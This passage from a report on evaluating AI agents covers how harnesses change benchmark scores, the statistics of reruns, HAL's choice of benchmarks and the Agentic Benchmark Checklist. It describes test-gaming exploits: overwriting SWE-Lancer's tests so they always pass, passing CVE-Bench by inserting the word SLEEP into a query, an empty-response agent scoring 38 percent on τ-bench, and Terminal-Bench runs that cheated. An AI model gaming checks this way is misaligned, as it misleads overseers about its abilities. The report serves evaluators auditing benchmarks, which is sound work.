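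Once all seven harnesses in that study had proper adapters, their scores with GLM 5.1 ranged from 62.9 to 73.1 percent. This 10.2-point difference is substantial, but only a fifth as large as the difference the adapter made. Running all 350 tasks cost $86 with the cheapest harness and $525 with the most expensive, which did not score highest.

The other common problem is relying on a single run, which can lead people to report a harness effect that further runs don't support. In their first runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, Liu and Han's three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second runs, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, and the difference was significant on a standard test. When both runs were combined, no difference between the harnesses was significant.

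Comparing more harnesses widens the expected gap between the best and worst scores, even if all the harnesses are equally good. Suppose chance alone moves each score by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is roughly what other researchers have found for reruns on SWE-bench Verified. The expected gap is then 1.7 points between two equally good harnesses, but 3.8 points between the best and worst of six. Chance variation of this size can't produce a gap of 23.8 points, but it can produce many of the smaller gains that developers announce.

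Small task sets can also hide a real effect. Only tasks that one harness solves and the other fails help show which is better. If the harnesses are equally good, each such task is equally likely to go either way, so the probability that the same harness solves all m of them is 2 × 0.5^m, which is 6.3 percent for five tasks and 3.1 percent for six. Two runs on the 45 hard tasks differ on about six, so even if one harness solved all of those, the difference would only just be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

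For larger sets, a common approximation gives the number of tasks needed to detect a real difference four times in five:

n ≈ 7.85 × d ÷ δ²,

where d is the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree and δ is the difference in pass rate. If d is 0.14, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 440 tasks, close to the size of Liu and Han's larger set. The Chinese company Zhipu AI has advertised a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code for its own harness. Detecting a gain that small from one run of each would take about 1,900 tasks, nearly four times as many as SWE-bench Verified has.

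### When the harness changes which model wins

Other experiments have found much larger effects. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses, plus Claude and GPT in their own companies' harnesses, on three benchmarks, for a total of 66 configurations. The table shows pass rates on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead in points |
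|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

Each figure comes from one scored run. Claude leads in OpenHands by only five tasks, and a rough calculation gives that lead a standard error of about 9 points, so it could well be chance. The gap between Claude and GPT changes by 38 points between OpenHands and Pi, which is about three standard errors. A change that large is unlikely to be chance, even though these are the two most extreme of the four harnesses, so the harness clearly affects how far GPT is ahead.

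The logs show how harnesses can have such effects. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck on a final command that never returned. GPT did well in Pi partly because it usually set its own limits. OpenHands stops a run when the model keeps repeating the same failed action. This rule ended 55 runs, including 48 in which Kimi K3 kept leaving out a required part of an editing command. Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. But the comparison wasn't quite equal, because Li and colleagues had to assemble that harness themselves from a framework, and on two of the benchmarks they set it to show the model how much time was left.

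A company's own harness was not reliably the best for its model. Claude Code gave Claude its best score on two benchmarks but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench, and Codex never gave GPT its best score.

The harness experiment in the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* paper looks more like Liu and Han's. Dan and colleagues ran three models on all 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. GLM-5.3's best and worst scores were 0.9 points apart, and Kimi K3's were 1.7 points apart. Inkling, the weakest of the three, scored 91.6 percent in OpenCode but 84.1 percent in Pi. GLM and Kimi solved at least 95 percent of the tasks in every harness, so a better harness could raise their scores very little. But Kimi used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent (2.6 million) as in Pi (1.3 million).

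### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well model rankings agree across harnesses. It reports agreement of 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, but only 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, where they use websites. The OnlineMind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from close to 0 to 0.58. Low agreement on web tasks would make sense, since the harness determines whether the model sees a page as text or as a screenshot, while almost any harness lets the model read the same files in a repository.

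Harnesses matter little on some simpler office work. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 combinations of model and harness on sorting notes and documents into folders. Average scores differed by about 27 points between models, but each harness changed scores by less than one point on average. GPT-6.1 Sol came first in all five harnesses. A harness has few chances to go wrong when the task is sorting 40 to 60 files. An attempt at a Terminal-Bench 4 task can last eight hours, so rules about time limits and stopping affect the score more.

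Some models are also more sensitive to the harness than others. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92.3 percent of tasks in Claude Code but 69.8 percent in Codex. GLM-5.1's score stayed within one point across four harnesses. In the later Harness-Bench runs, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode but 25.9 in a harness called Goose, because it kept calling file-reading tools that Goose doesn't have. Other models read the files through the command line.

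How much the harness matters relative to the model also depends on which models are compared. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested personal-assistant tasks such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. In a typical harness, the best and worst of 18 models were 47.9 points apart, while a typical model's best and worst harness were 8.3 points apart. Among the five best models, the gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. Choosing a good model therefore matters far more than choosing a harness overall, but the two matter about equally when choosing among the leading models. Three different models came first in at least one of the five harnesses. Some of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the harnesses tested, but it did not score highest.

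Even the same kind of statistic can be misleading when compared across studies. Dan and colleagues attribute 0.3 percent of the variation in their results to the harness, while Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, attribute about a quarter of theirs to the harness and its interaction with the model. These figures are closer than they look because the two studies measure variation differently. Dan and colleagues analyze individual passes and failures, where most of the variation comes from differences between tasks and from chance. Wang and colleagues average over tasks first, which removes most of that variation. In Dan and colleagues' data, the model accounts for 2.65 percent of the variation, the harness for 0.29 percent and their interaction for 0.36 percent. Of the variation due to these three, the harness and the interaction make up 0.65 of 3.30, or about a fifth.

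The evidence suggests that established coding harnesses usually give similar pass rates on software repair, but a particular pairing of model and harness can gain or lose 10 points or more, especially on long tasks. Nobody can yet predict which ones will, so a buyer should test the exact pairing it plans to use, on its own kind of work.

### Baselines, reruns and costs

An easy way to judge an elaborate harness is to compare it with a baseline in which the same model attempts the same tasks using only bash, the standard command-line program on most Linux computers. mini-SWE-agent is the usual choice for this baseline. If a new harness scores 72 percent, the baseline scores 70 percent, and reruns differ by 3 points, the comparison has not yet shown that the extra tools help.

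The bash-only harness mini-SWE-agent can't shorten its history, so with Qwen3.8-27B it ran out of context space on 11 of the 45 hard tasks in one run. The other harnesses failed most of those tasks too. Tasks on websites need a different baseline, such as a simple browser with a few basic actions.

Liu and Han recommend publishing a rerun with every claimed difference between harnesses. Running each harness twice gives only a rough estimate of chance variation, but that is much better than none. An evaluator who can't do reruns should at least avoid ranking harnesses whose scores are a few points apart.

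The comparison should also include cost, preferably per solved task, so that failed attempts count. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per attempt in Pi and solved 60.3 percent of tasks, or about $7.70 per solved task. In DeepSeek Harness it cost $19.94 per attempt and solved 52.4 percent, or about $38 per solved task. A buyer who looked only at pass rates would see an 8-point difference, which might be chance, and miss the fivefold difference in cost per solved task.

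### The case for mandatory disclosure

Zhang and colleagues argue that no one should use an agent benchmark to compare models unless the harness is public. Leaderboards often attribute scores to the model alone, so readers may mistake a better harness for a better model. Researchers also can't reproduce a result without knowing the harness. Companies may spend money on training when improving the harness would have helped more.

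One proposal is to publish a "Harness Card" with each score. The card would describe where the agent runs and with what limits, which tools it has, how it manages its record, when it retries or stops, what it logs, how it checks its work, and what it may do. Under this proposal, comparisons between models should either use one fixed harness or test every model in several. The second design needs at least two models, each tested in the same two harnesses.

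Zhang and colleagues go further and claim that, for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters at least as much as the model. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Pass rates changed by 8.5 to 13 points between harnesses and by 2.5 to 5 points between models.

That experiment shows that a harness can matter more than the model, but not that it usually does. Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores and built harnesses meant to differ, from one with no retries or checks to one with many. They also count six reversals out of a possible nine in the ranking of two models, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one task in one of the two runs.

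Even if most harnesses give similar results, readers need to know which harness produced a score, in case it is one of the exceptions.

Claude Opus 5's scores on Terminal-Bench 4 ranged from 30 to 57 percent across harnesses. However, its results stayed steady with fewer tools, which gives some support to the view that better models will soon make harnesses unimportant. Zhang and colleagues reply that companies have kept redesigning their harnesses as models improved, rather than getting rid of them.

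Even if everyone used one standard harness, it would suit some models better than others. With Pi as the standard, GPT-6 Astra would score far higher than Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4, while with OpenHands the two would score about the same. However, Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and Zhang and colleagues accept this as one valid method.

One could also object that separating the model from the harness is artificial because customers buy them as one product. Zhang and colleagues agree that a buyer should judge the whole product, but they criticize using its score to rank the models.

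Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not stop a company from picking the harness that makes its model look best. A company could try ten harnesses and publish a complete card for the best one. Readers would also need to know how many it tried, and whether it also picked the best of them for each rival model.

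## How do evaluators apply the criteria when they conflict?

Few benchmarks meet all four criteria, so evaluators have to decide which criteria to give up. Kapoor and colleagues faced this problem when they built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), and published the full list of benchmarks they considered.

### How HAL chose its benchmarks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) describes how Kapoor and colleagues chose benchmarks. They started with five areas where people build and use agents: web navigation, software engineering, scientific research, customer service and cybersecurity. They surveyed 30 benchmarks that researchers and AI companies used, and set out to choose one to three from each area. They looked for high construct validity, meaning that a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure, and they wanted the whole set to cover typical uses of agents. They postponed cybersecurity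 because its benchmarks were hard to connect to HAL's software.

That left nine benchmarks. Online Mind2Web, AssistantBench and GAIA cover the web. CORE-Bench Hard, ScienceAgentBench and SciCode cover research. SWE-bench Verified Mini and USACO cover software, and τ-bench's airline tasks cover customer service.

Applying all four criteria strictly would leave at most three of the nine benchmarks, because only the web benchmarks require browsing. A leaderboard of those three would not help anyone choose a coding agent.

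USACO is the clearest mismatch with the criterion of practical tasks. Its 307 problems come from the USA Computing Olympiad, a programming contest, and nobody outside a contest needs them solved. But Kapoor and colleagues justify their set of benchmarks as a whole, and one aim of the set was to test whether agents can write correct code. USACO suits that aim because its problems come with exhaustive tests. It is also fairly cheap, at $79 for an average run, compared with $326 for SWE-bench Verified Mini, which has only 50 tasks.

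In HAL's results, the rank correlation between USACO, which uses contest problems, and SWE-bench Verified Mini, which tests practical programming, was only 0.09 across about a dozen model configurations. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher, but these results don't support choosing a coding agent by its USACO score. They do suggest that USACO measures something SWE-bench doesn't, which makes it useful on a leaderboard meant to be broad.

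τ-bench fails the fourth criterion because agents can use only its own functions. But it was the only customer-service benchmark among the 30, while software engineering had 13. Kapoor and colleagues could include it or leave customer service out. They knew it had faults, and they list their use of it, when the newer τ²-bench had fixed several, among HAL's limitations. Coverage mattered more to them than either problem.

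That choice caused trouble later, because one of the harnesses in τ-bench's official repository shows the agent worked examples that included actual test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on runs, when they used a language model to go through the logs. According to Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* page, they removed the results in December 2025.

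Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 tasks. The *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26 gives examples, including answer keys that require the agent to cancel flights when the airline's policy forbids it. The best accuracy on the original set is 58.8 percent, while Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an agent with 83.1 percent on the cleaned set. Faulty tasks evidently accounted for much of the benchmark's apparent room for improvement.

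CORE-Bench, another of the nine benchmarks, has since run out of room for improvement. On its *HAL* page, the Princeton University team calls the benchmark solved because Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 77.8 percent with the automatic grader and 95.5 percent after people corrected the grader's mistakes. The team has paused adding new models to HAL and is now measuring how reliable agents are.

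### What the four criteria leave out

A benchmark could meet all four criteria and still have a grader that is wrong. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) offer the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch this problem. They based it on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults, and their own experience of building benchmarks.

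The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The checks include whether the agent can get at the answers, whether anything is left over from the previous run, and whether an automatic solver proves that the task is possible. Outcome validity means that a pass from the grader indicates success. These checks depend on the type of grader. If the grader searches the agent's reply for a phrase, for example, the evaluator should make sure that an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer. The reporting checks include whether the designers publish known faults, statistical uncertainty and the score of a trivial agent.

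Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. They found task validity problems in seven, outcome validity problems in seven, and reporting gaps in all ten. The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, scores benchmarks out of 100 on each part of the checklist, based on the share of applicable checks they pass. Here are six of the ten.

| Benchmark | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting |
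|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| GAIA | 60 | 100 | 54 |
| τ-bench | 100 | 50 | 46 |
| OSWorld | 80 | 67 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 50 | 31 |
| KernelBench | 80 | 0 | 54 |

Some benchmarks had severe faults. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's own computer. An agent could overwrite the archived files without the password, so it could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100 percent. KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, tested that code on too narrow a range of inputs, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

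Choosing practical tasks that involve browsing can make correct grading harder. OSWorld used live web pages, which made its tasks realistic, but its grader looked for particular elements on those pages. By 2025, changes to the pages had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. Zhu and colleagues found that this made one agent's score on those tasks 28 points too low.

A benchmark with a good checklist score can also have flawed tasks. SWE-bench Verified got full marks for task validity because every task came from a real issue with a real fix, but OpenAI's audit later found serious flaws in 82 of them. The checklist works well for finding weaknesses in how a benchmark works, but someone still has to read the individual tasks.

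### The agent that did nothing

The best-known result from the checklist concerns τ-bench, where 38 percent of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible. Zhu's talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* gives the example of a customer who asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket for a refund. A good agent looks up the ticket, sees that it is non-refundable and refuses. The grader passes the agent because the database is correctly left unchanged.

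An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses, and it scored 38 percent on the airline tasks, compared with 35 percent for an agent running GPT-4o. Only 6 percent of the shop tasks are impossible, so doing nothing is much less effective there.

A fault like this one can be hard to classify. Zhu and colleagues introduce it as a failure of task validity but count it under outcome validity in their detailed assessment, which is how τ-bench got 100 for task validity.

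The impossible tasks also make ordinary scores hard to interpret. Suppose an agent passes 58.8 percent of the airline tasks. If it passes all of the impossible 38 percent, it passes only (58.8 − 38) ÷ 62, or 34 percent, of the tasks that require it to do something. But if it fails all the impossible ones, perhaps because it gives a refund to anyone who asks, it passes 58.8 ÷ 62, or 95 percent, of the rest. An airline would have different worries about these two agents but couldn't distinguish them by their overall scores.

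Removing the impossible tasks would be a mistake, because refusing is part of the job. An evaluator can report scores for possible and impossible tasks separately, or require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer why it can't help. Running a do-nothing agent first is also worthwhile, since it takes almost no effort. At least eight of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had no reported score for any trivial agent.

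### Eight candidates compared

The next table compares eight benchmarks on the four criteria and on grading. The GAIA score comes from HAL and the τ²-bench score from OpenRouter. For OSWorld-Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, the table gives the number of tiers that Dong and colleagues found among the top ten agents, which shows better than a score would whether the benchmark can still rank them.

| Benchmark | Practical tasks? | Latest top score or ranking | Browsing and tools? | Free choice of tools? | Known weakness in grading |
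|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Partly, with some puzzles | 74.5% (2025 model) | Both | Yes | Answers to the public questions are online |
| AgentBench | Partly, with a card game and riddles | Unclear | Both, in simulated settings | Varies by environment | Overall score mixes games with work |
| τ²-bench, airline | Yes | 79.9% (October 2026) | Tools only | No | Can pass an agent that exploits a faulty tool |
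| OSWorld-Verified | Yes | Top ten in two tiers (2026) | Both | Partly | Page changes broke tasks in the original OSWorld |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Mostly | Top ten in one tier (2026) | Tools only | Yes | Some runs passed by cheating |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 93.9% (April 2026) | Tools only | Yes | Flaws in at least 82 of 500 tasks |
| The Agent Company | Yes, in a simulated firm | 33.1% (June 2025) | Both | Yes | A language model judges some steps |
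| BrowseComp | Partly, with contrived questions | 93.3% for several agents (2026) | Browsing | Yes | Checkers could confirm only 830 of 1,005 answers |

The Agent Company comes closest to meeting all four criteria. But its score is from mid-2025, so an evaluator would have to run a current model on it to see how much room for improvement is left.

OSWorld-Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 have almost opposite strengths. OSWorld-Verified requires browsing and can still separate some of the leading agents, while Terminal-Bench gives developers more freedom to choose their agent's tools.

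The importance of each criterion depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company buying a customer-service agent may not care about browsing, for example, so counting the criteria that each benchmark meets would be a poor way to choose.

### Comparing two agent designs

Free choice of tools can conflict with room for improvement. Suppose a team wants to know whether new search and editing tools help its coding agent. τ²-bench won't work because the team can't install the tools. SWE-bench Verified allows them, but the best models already solve nearly all of its tasks.

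If a benchmark lets the team choose the agent's tools but leaves little room for improvement, the team should still prefer it to one with fixed tools. The team can't do its test with fixed tools, but it can create room for improvement by running both versions of the agent with a weaker model that passes about half the tasks. Weaker models may benefit more from extra tools, as GPT-4 Turbo seems to have done, so the team should repeat the test on harder tasks with the model it plans to use.

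SWE-bench Verified's faults also matter less in this comparison. A task that nobody can pass lowers both versions' scores equally. If 16 percent of tasks are like that, a true difference of 5 points on the sound tasks shrinks to 0.84 × 5, or 4.2 points, across the whole benchmark. The team would need about 19 percent more tasks to detect it than if every task were sound, by the previous section's sample-size approximation. The effect of memorised fixes should mostly cancel out too, because both versions use the same model.

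A team with a web agent might choose Online Mind2Web, which has practical tasks on websites and doesn't prescribe which tools the agent uses. The team should test more than one model, because which harness scores higher can depend on the model. In HAL, Kapoor and colleagues compared the harness Browser-Use with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. SeeAct scored higher with GPT-5 (42 percent to 32 percent), but Browser-Use scored higher with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (38 percent to 28 percent).

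Benchmarks with realistic browsing can be expensive to run. Online Mind2Web was the most costly of HAL's nine benchmarks, at an average of $452 per run. Kapoor and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 4.1 on it because they expected that to cost about $20,000, and they ran most of HAL's configurations only once. A team that can't afford repeated runs may learn more from a cheaper benchmark with less realistic browsing.

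### Buying a customer-service agent

An airline buying a customer-service agent should give practical tasks priority over free choice of tools when it chooses a benchmark. τ²-bench tests roughly the right work, unlike SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering. τ²-bench fixes the tools and involves no web browsing, but neither limitation matters much here, because the airline's booking system determines what the agent can do and the agent has little need to search the web.

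The airline should avoid the original τ-bench because nearly half of its airline tasks have faults. Sierra, which made the benchmark, has since released τ³-bench, with corrections to the existing tasks. The new version also tests voice agents and agents that have to search large collections of internal company documents. The document tasks would suit an airline whose rules are spread over many manuals. Sierra also builds customer-service agents, so a buyer comparing Sierra's product with a rival's should run its own tests too.

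A model's published score may not match the performance a buyer gets from a particular provider. OpenRouter runs τ²-bench's airline tasks mainly to compare the companies that serve a model, which is another use that fixed tools suit well. Kapoor and colleagues report that Together AI, which hosts models, once replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version without changing the name customers used to request it. The airline should test the agent through the provider it will use afterwards.

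Evaluators should also run each task several times, because agents with similar accuracy can differ in how dependable they are. On Princeton University's cleaned tasks, the agent with 83.1 percent accuracy scored 0.77 for outcome consistency, which reflects how often repeated runs of a task end the same way. An agent with 80.8 percent accuracy scored only 0.65. Consistency alone is a poor guide, though. An agent with 32.1 percent accuracy scored 0.69, presumably because it kept failing the same tasks.

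### Putting a limit on dangerous abilities

To show that a model can't do something dangerous, an evaluator needs tasks that the model fails even with the best available tools. τ²-bench is unsuitable because its tasks are harmless and its fixed tools could hold the model back. SWE-bench Verified is now too easy to provide an upper bound. Princeton University names safety researchers as one of the four groups HAL serves, but HAL isn't much help either because its work on cybersecurity, where these researchers may need evidence most, was postponed.

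HAL's list of 30 included two cybersecurity benchmarks. CyBench did very well on the checklist, partly because people verified its tasks and each task has an automatic solution. But it dates from 2024 and is probably too easy for today's leading models.

In CVE-Bench, agents attack web applications with real vulnerabilities. Zhu and colleagues, some of whom built CVE-Bench, used the checklist to repair it. One type of attack extracts information by making a database pause and timing its response. To detect this attack, the grader checked only whether the SLEEP command appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points. Another fault gave agents a shortcut to a server they were supposed to reach only by attacking the application. Removing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10 percent.

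Both faults made agents look more dangerous than they were, which can cause a false alarm. When testing for danger, the opposite error is worse because it makes a model look safer than it is. For the airline, though, false passes are worse because it might buy an agent that doesn't work.

The conflict that decides this case is between room for improvement and correct grading. The evaluator needs tasks that no model has solved, but those are also the tasks most likely to be broken. Suppose a model fails all n tasks of some kind. If the tasks are sound and the results independent, the 95 percent upper limit on its success rate is

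1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 tasks, the limit is about 14 percent. If five of the 20 turn out to be impossible, only 15 count and the limit rises to about 18 percent. The evaluator should therefore have a working solution for every task the model fails, as CyBench does.

Evaluators may also have to set aside their preference for practical tasks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that tests before release can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities if the model can get better at a task by repeating it. Epoch AI looks for such learning with EBR-bench, in which a model plays a long strategy board game repeatedly. So far, models have improved little, if at all, from one game to the next.

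This board game tests whether a model learns from repeated attempts, which a single attempt at a practical task can't test, though an evaluator who insisted on practical tasks would reject it. A model that doesn't learn from the game might still learn from repeated attempts to break into a network, so the evaluator should also give the model repeated attempts at that dangerous task, in a sealed environment.
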